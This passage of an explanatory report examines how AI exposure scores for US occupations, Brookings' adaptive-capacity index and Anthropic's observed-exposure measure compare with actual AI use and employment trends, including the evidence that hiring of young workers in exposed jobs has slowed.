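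Brookings' own 2024 label, "more likely to automate", is simpler. It helps distinguish replacement from assistance for a single task, but it doesn't establish what will happen to the whole job. In Papanikolaou's example, the expense report might well get this label, but the economist who no longer has to file it would still have a job.

### Who could cope with losing a job?

In January 2026 Brookings turned from exposure to "adaptive capacity", Manning and colleagues' term for how well workers could manage a job change if AI displaced them. The researchers estimate it for 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of US workers.

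The index has four parts. Savings are the median worker's wealth after unsecured debts, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles. Age is the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score. Density is the number of workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work, as a rough guide to local opportunities. Skill transferability compares an occupation's skills and activities in O\*NET with those of others:

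transferability = sum over occupations of (jobs × similarity × (1 + projected growth)) ÷ sum of (jobs × (1 + projected growth))

An occupation therefore scores well if its skills suit many large or growing occupations. Manning and Aguirre trim extreme values, convert each part to a standardized score and average the four with equal weights. They then rank the averages, so a result of 75 out of 100 means the typical worker in the occupation is better placed than 75% of US workers.

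Occupations with nearly identical exposure can end up far apart:

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (out of 100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| General secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |

Exposure and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, 4.5 million are between the median and the bottom quarter, and 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter. Women make up about 86% of this last group, who mostly do clerical and administrative work.

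Brookings describes 26.5 million highly exposed workers as well equipped to change jobs because they score above the median on its index, but the index only compares workers with each other. About half of all US workers score above the median by definition, compared with 71% of the highly exposed. The highly exposed therefore have a real advantage, but this doesn't show that either group would cope well.

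The map of vulnerable workers looks very different from the map of exposure. San Jose has high exposure, but only 2.9% of its workers are in jobs with both high exposure and low adaptive capacity, compared with 3.9% nationally. The share is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and governments employ many clerical staff. But the differences are small. The share is between 3.1% and 5.2% in 90% of the 927 areas studied, so a worker's occupation predicts vulnerability much better than their town does.

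### 3.3, 6.1 or 7.2 million?

The number of vulnerable workers varies between versions of the study. The working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) gives 6.1 million, but the NBER's abstract for Manning and Aguirre's book chapter gives 3.3 million. In the same book, *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, gives 7.2 million, citing a 2025 version of the study.

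The 3.3 million figure comes from a smaller sample of 300 occupations, which cover 91.9% of the workforce. Neither abstract explains the difference, but the missing occupations probably account for only part of it. To account for all of it, nearly half of the roughly 6 million people in those occupations would have to be both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

The cut-off probably matters more. Ten occupations make up the 6.1 million, and general office clerks account for 2.5 million of it. Their score of 22 puts them just inside the bottom quarter, so a small revision to that score that lifted it above 25 would reduce the total to 3.6 million. Receptionists, who score 30, are just outside the group, and including them would add almost a million. The finding that clerical workers are the most vulnerable is much firmer than any of the three totals.

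### If displacement comes

The study can help a government decide which workers would need the most support after losing a job, but it can't show how many will lose one because it assumes displacement instead of predicting it. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge this and add that no strong predictor of displacement exists yet. A marketing manager could still face a greater overall risk than an office clerk if AI turned out to be much more likely to replace marketing managers.

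*An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilds Manning and Aguirre's index with public data and finds a correlation of 0.47 between exposure and adaptive capacity. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on the commercial data used in the original to measure density. This confirms the calculation, but it doesn't show whether people with high adaptive capacity scores recover better from losing a job.

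Highly exposed workers may not always adapt well if they lose their jobs. Of the four parts of the resilience measure, savings correlate most strongly with exposure (0.59, compared with 0.23 for skill transferability), so exposed workers look resilient more because they have money than because their skills transfer easily. Savings let people keep up their spending and search for longer, but the research that Manning and Aguirre review offers little evidence that savings lead to better pay in the next job. One study they cite found that displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school, although another found smaller losses among the better educated.

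Papanikolaou questions several choices in the index. It leaves out housing, the main form of saving for many households. Young workers may switch occupations more easily, but they also have more future earnings to lose. He would rather base the weights on evidence about what helps displaced workers than weight every part equally.

Retraining may help less when jobs are scarce and more people need it. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, an NBER study of relatively low-income displaced workers, finds that training raised the earnings of AI-exposed workers by around $1,470 per quarter. Less exposed workers gained more, and the positive returns came mostly from recent years when employers were short of staff.

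The index is also least reliable if AI displaces people in many related occupations at once. A web developer's skills transfer well to other computer jobs, and the formula counts those jobs as opportunities even if AI threatens them too. Workers in jobs with low exposure could also be affected. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerical workers moving into child care, where extra competition could make existing workers more vulnerable even though AI can do little of their work.

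## Have AI use and employment followed the exposure scores?

Workers in highly exposed occupations tend to use AI more, but the scores are a poor guide to use in some occupations, especially clerical ones, where far fewer people use AI than the scores predict. The link with employment is weaker. Most studies find little effect on the workforce as a whole, but several find that young people in exposed occupations have more trouble getting hired. Economists disagree about how much of that trouble AI has caused.

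### Who uses AI at work?

In an early study from October 2025, the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, compared exposure scores with data on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Molly Kinder, who led Brookings' 2024 report, co-wrote the study with three others. It found "little correlation", according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. Coding dominated the conversations, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at it.

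Surveying workers avoids relying on one company's customers. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, Ogut and Yin (2026) compared exposure with the AI use that workers in 333 occupations reported in 2024, and found a rank correlation of only 0.28. Noise probably explains part of this weak correlation, because a wave of the survey they used reaches about 5,000 people, which would average 15 per occupation even if all of them had jobs.

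Bick, Blandin and colleagues, who run the survey, got higher figures for most scores from later and larger samples in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They pooled four waves from August 2025 to May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important O\*NET tasks for their occupation, then asked which ones they performed and which ones generative AI regularly helped with. The table shows how closely each score matches the share of an occupation's workers who use generative AI for their job.

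| Score | Brookings reports that used it | Correlation with use |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | November 2019 | 0.48 |
| Eloundou, half credit for tasks that need extra software | 2024 and February 2025 | 0.63 |
| Eloundou, no credit for those tasks | None | 0.21 |
| Eloundou, full credit for those tasks | None | 0.70 |
| AIOE | None | 0.73 |

The version of the Eloundou scores that Brookings used explains 40% of the variation in AI use between occupations, as measured by the squared correlation. The Webb scores explain 23%. The AIOE explains the most, at 53%, even though it came out before ChatGPT.

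The largest gaps between predicted and actual AI use are in clerical work. Bick and colleagues would expect 54% of receptionists to use AI based on the full-credit Eloundou scores, but only 8% do. For medical secretaries, the figures are 61% and 17%. The researchers suggest that confidential data, compliance rules and limited technical skills may keep these workers from using AI. By contrast, 61% of construction equipment operators reported using AI, three times the predicted share. That result may be due to chance, since an occupation needed only 20 respondents to be included.

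Clerical jobs are part of the reason Brookings' 2024 report found women more exposed than men, so low AI use in those jobs weakens that finding as a guide to who works with AI today. But low use doesn't show that clerical jobs are safe, because an employer can install an automated phone system that the receptionist never uses. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults by the research group Epoch AI, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Those answers don't necessarily mean that anyone lost a job, but they do show that AI can replace the work of someone other than the person using it.

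Use also varies widely within occupations. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The share was above 20% in four out of five occupations, but above 70% in only one in six. Bick and colleagues found that occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in whether individuals use AI. Maps that give everyone in an occupation the same score can't show the rest of that variation.

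Surveys of firms give lower figures. TechInformed reports that 18% of firms surveyed by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and January 2026 had used AI in a business function during the previous two weeks. Those firms accounted for 32% of employment, so AI use was more common in larger firms. The gap with the worker survey is unsurprising, because people can use a chatbot at work even if their employer hasn't adopted one.

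### Anthropic's measure of observed exposure

In 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined the Eloundou scores with data on Claude in a measure they call observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could speed it up and people already bring it to Claude often enough for work. Fully automated use gets full weight. Augmentative use, where Claude helps and the person stays involved, gets half. The researchers then average the tasks by the time each one takes:

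observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight for how people use Claude)

A job with four equally long tasks scores 37.5% (0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) if people automate one task with Claude, get its help with another and rarely use it for the other two.

Observed exposure is far lower than the Eloundou scores. For computing and mathematical jobs it is 33%, compared with 94% on the Eloundou scale. Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, and 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero. A task counts once enough people bring it to Claude, even if many others still do it themselves, so the 75% score doesn't mean that Claude does three-quarters of programmers' work.

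Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the Eloundou scores and observed exposure across 756 occupations. Some of that agreement is built in, because observed exposure uses the Eloundou scores, so the correlation is weaker evidence against the Yale result than it appears. Anthropic also reports that 97% of the tasks it saw people bring to Claude were ones the raters had considered feasible. Even if people use Claude almost entirely for exposed tasks, they may not use it for most exposed tasks.

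The measure is seriously biased towards Claude's customers. Computing and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of US employment, but Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that such work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those by business customers. An occupation's high score may therefore reflect Claude's popularity there rather than AI's usefulness.

Yin and Ogut's correction replaces each occupation's share of conversations with its share of employment. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replace statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The correction probably goes too far, because it removes real differences in use along with the bias. Programmers, for example, use Claude heavily partly because it is good at programming. The correction also tends to raise the ranking of large occupations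 such as cashiers, however little they use AI.

Reweighting can't fix another weakness of conversation data. The software that sorts conversations into O\*NET tasks has their text but usually no information about the user's job. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing documents, a task that belongs to occupations with only 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's request for help with a contract may therefore raise the score for editors.

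### The June 2026 county map

Brookings Metro used Anthropic's measure for its next map. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) compared counties' exposure with their votes in the 2024 presidential election. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic. The researchers attribute this to where office workers live and warn that the correlation doesn't show causation.

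The best-known places stayed near the top or bottom of the ranking. Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, was again among the most exposed, as were San Francisco, Manhattan and Seattle's King County. Nevada, home to Las Vegas, ranked last among the states. Muro and colleagues don't compare the new ranking with the one from 2025, so it is unclear how much places in the middle moved.

The 2026 percentages are much lower than those from 2025. The 62 Democratic counties score between 14% and 19%, whereas San Jose scored 43% in February 2025. This doesn't mean that exposure fell, because the 2025 figures estimate how much work a language model could speed up, while the 2026 figures count only tasks that people already bring to Claude, with augmentative use given half weight.

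As in 2025, the brief also wrongly presents an average score as a share of workers. It says that people in the occupations concerned already use AI "to automate work more than augment it", but a positive score doesn't show this. If Claude assisted with tasks that fill 40% of working time but automated none, the occupation would still score 20%.

Like the earlier maps, this one gives an occupation the same score everywhere, so it doesn't show where people actually use Claude.

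### Employment across the whole workforce

The Yale study also looked for effects on jobs in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The shares of workers in high-, medium- and low-exposure jobs barely changed, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise. The mix of occupations shifted slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. According to Brookings, the method might miss small effects but would detect large ones. Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that in June 2026 the Budget Lab was still finding no major unemployment from AI.

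Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reached a similar result using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure with the 30% who had none. The difference in unemployment between the two groups had grown since late 2022, but the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. Their test could detect an increase of roughly one percentage point, so it could have missed a rise from 3% to 3.5% among exposed workers.

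According to Brookings' review of the research, Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used the same survey in 2025 and found that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a study of the US and Europe that found no job losses from firms' adoption of AI.

### Young workers

However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The paper used monthly records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work, and it remained with technology firms excluded.

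The 16% fall is relative to less exposed occupations, so part of it could come from growth in those occupations, and it isn't the share of these young workers who lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to slower hiring.

Other evidence points the same way, though less strongly. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study, found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. Anthropic found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, a result that was "just barely statistically significant". Some of those who weren't hired may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to school.

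The evidence on pay is less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment adjusted more than wages, but Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in occupations with high Claude use and no detectable effect on employment. Their study covers workers of all ages, so a fall in hiring among the young might not show up in the average.

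### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

The main challenge to the findings on young workers concerns timing. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings fell more in exposed occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out that November. According to Brookings, they think rising interest rates fit the timing better than AI does. Morgan Frank and colleagues reported similar results in 2026.

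Higher interest rates could produce much of the same pattern. They make investment more expensive, and firms that want to save money often stop hiring before they lay people off. A stop in hiring hurts young people most. Many exposed jobs are also in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this objection by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company that cuts hiring in every role wouldn't produce their result. But the control wouldn't remove the effect of higher interest rates if they led firms to cut junior programmers more than other junior staff. The decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, but AI could still be one reason it continued.

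### What the late-2026 studies found

Several studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that exposed workers are having more trouble finding jobs than keeping them. In a Cleveland Fed study, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations weren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster, but they took longer to find new ones. This conflicts with Eckhardt and Goldschlag's result from the previous year. Conditions may have worsened in between, or the results may differ because the studies measure exposure differently.

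In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed also found that job-finding rates fell more for highly exposed workers. But in a companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall in job-finding since mid-2023. AI can't easily explain that half. Borovičková and Macaluso call exposure "an important but not dominant factor".

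Two September studies of graduates seem to disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that the most AI-exposed new graduates had initial employment declines of five percentage points and earnings declines of 13%.

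Both can be right, because graduates in exposed subjects can do badly without changing the average for all graduates very much. A graduate who settles for a worse-paid job also doesn't count as unemployed, and the Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to moves into lower-paying sectors.

These results help explain why national unemployment has been such a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Hiring can therefore stall while unemployment stays low, though a single month is almost no evidence about AI.

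### The score can change the answer

Researchers can also get different results from the same employment data with different exposure scores. Ogut and Yin tested six sets of scores on 8.9 million observations of US workers from 2015 to 2024. With the original Eloundou scores, three newer sets of AI-generated ratings and the AIOE, employment in more exposed occupations fell relative to employment in less exposed ones after 2022. With the Webb scores, the estimated relative change was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero.

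Exposed occupations therefore show no sign of lost employment under the scores behind Brookings' November 2019 report, but they show a decline under those behind the 2024 report. Ogut and Yin don't claim that AI caused the decline, because employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic.

Scores based on AI use have the same problem. Yin and Ogut found that exposure based on consumer conversations with Claude was associated with lower employment, and exposure based on business use with slightly higher employment, though the second result was not statistically significant. When they corrected for who uses each product, the estimated fall in employment shrank by 93% for Anthropic's measure and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's Copilot.

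### Have exposed places lost more jobs?

A direct test of the maps would check whether places with higher scores have lost more jobs. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test. It groups new unemployment insurance claims by the exposure of the claimant's occupation. Its data showed no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. In the September update, the three-month average of these claims fell by 4.4% on a measure of potential exposure and by 9.1% on a measure of observed exposure.

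In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, unemployment insurance claims from highly exposed workers rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and stayed high. Claims also rose among college-educated workers in exposed occupations across California. This fits the Brookings maps, which put San Jose and San Francisco near the top, but the Bay Area also has many technology firms that over-hired during the pandemic, which could also explain the rise. Data from one region can't show which explanation is right or test the maps' ranking of hundreds of other regions. Claims data also leave out graduates who never found a first job, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest.

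Yin and colleagues' county study related local exposure to local employment, but its results differed depending on which AI model had rated the tasks.

### Why have the effects been small?

Brookings favours slow adoption as the explanation. Computers and the internet took decades to change workplaces because firms first had to invest and reorganise. Privacy and liability rules now slow the use of AI in law, finance and medicine. The finding that most occupations include both people who use AI and people who don't supports this view. If this view is right, effects should grow as use spreads. Bick and colleagues find signs that people who learn to use AI for one task go on to use it for others.

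Poor measurement could also hide an effect, because putting many workers in the wrong group makes the exposed and unexposed groups look more alike than they are. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Anthropic's measure includes real use and still shows no clear rise in unemployment. Yin and Ogut's corrections also suggest that a biased measure can exaggerate an effect. Demand for cheaper output may have protected some jobs, so the true effects could be small even where the scores are accurate.

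Others expect the larger effects to come from stronger models and from firms that redesign whole processes around them. Brookings noted in 2025 that about half of Claude chatbot use was augmentative, but 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were automated. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' employment records stop in September 2025 and Ogut and Yin's in 2024, so neither study can show how the AI agents of late 2026 will affect hiring.

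According to Brookings' 2026 review, the research is at an early stage, and even sound findings about today's models are weak signals about the future. The review also treats companies' statements with caution, because a chief executive who over-hired after the pandemic has a good reason to blame layoffs on AI.
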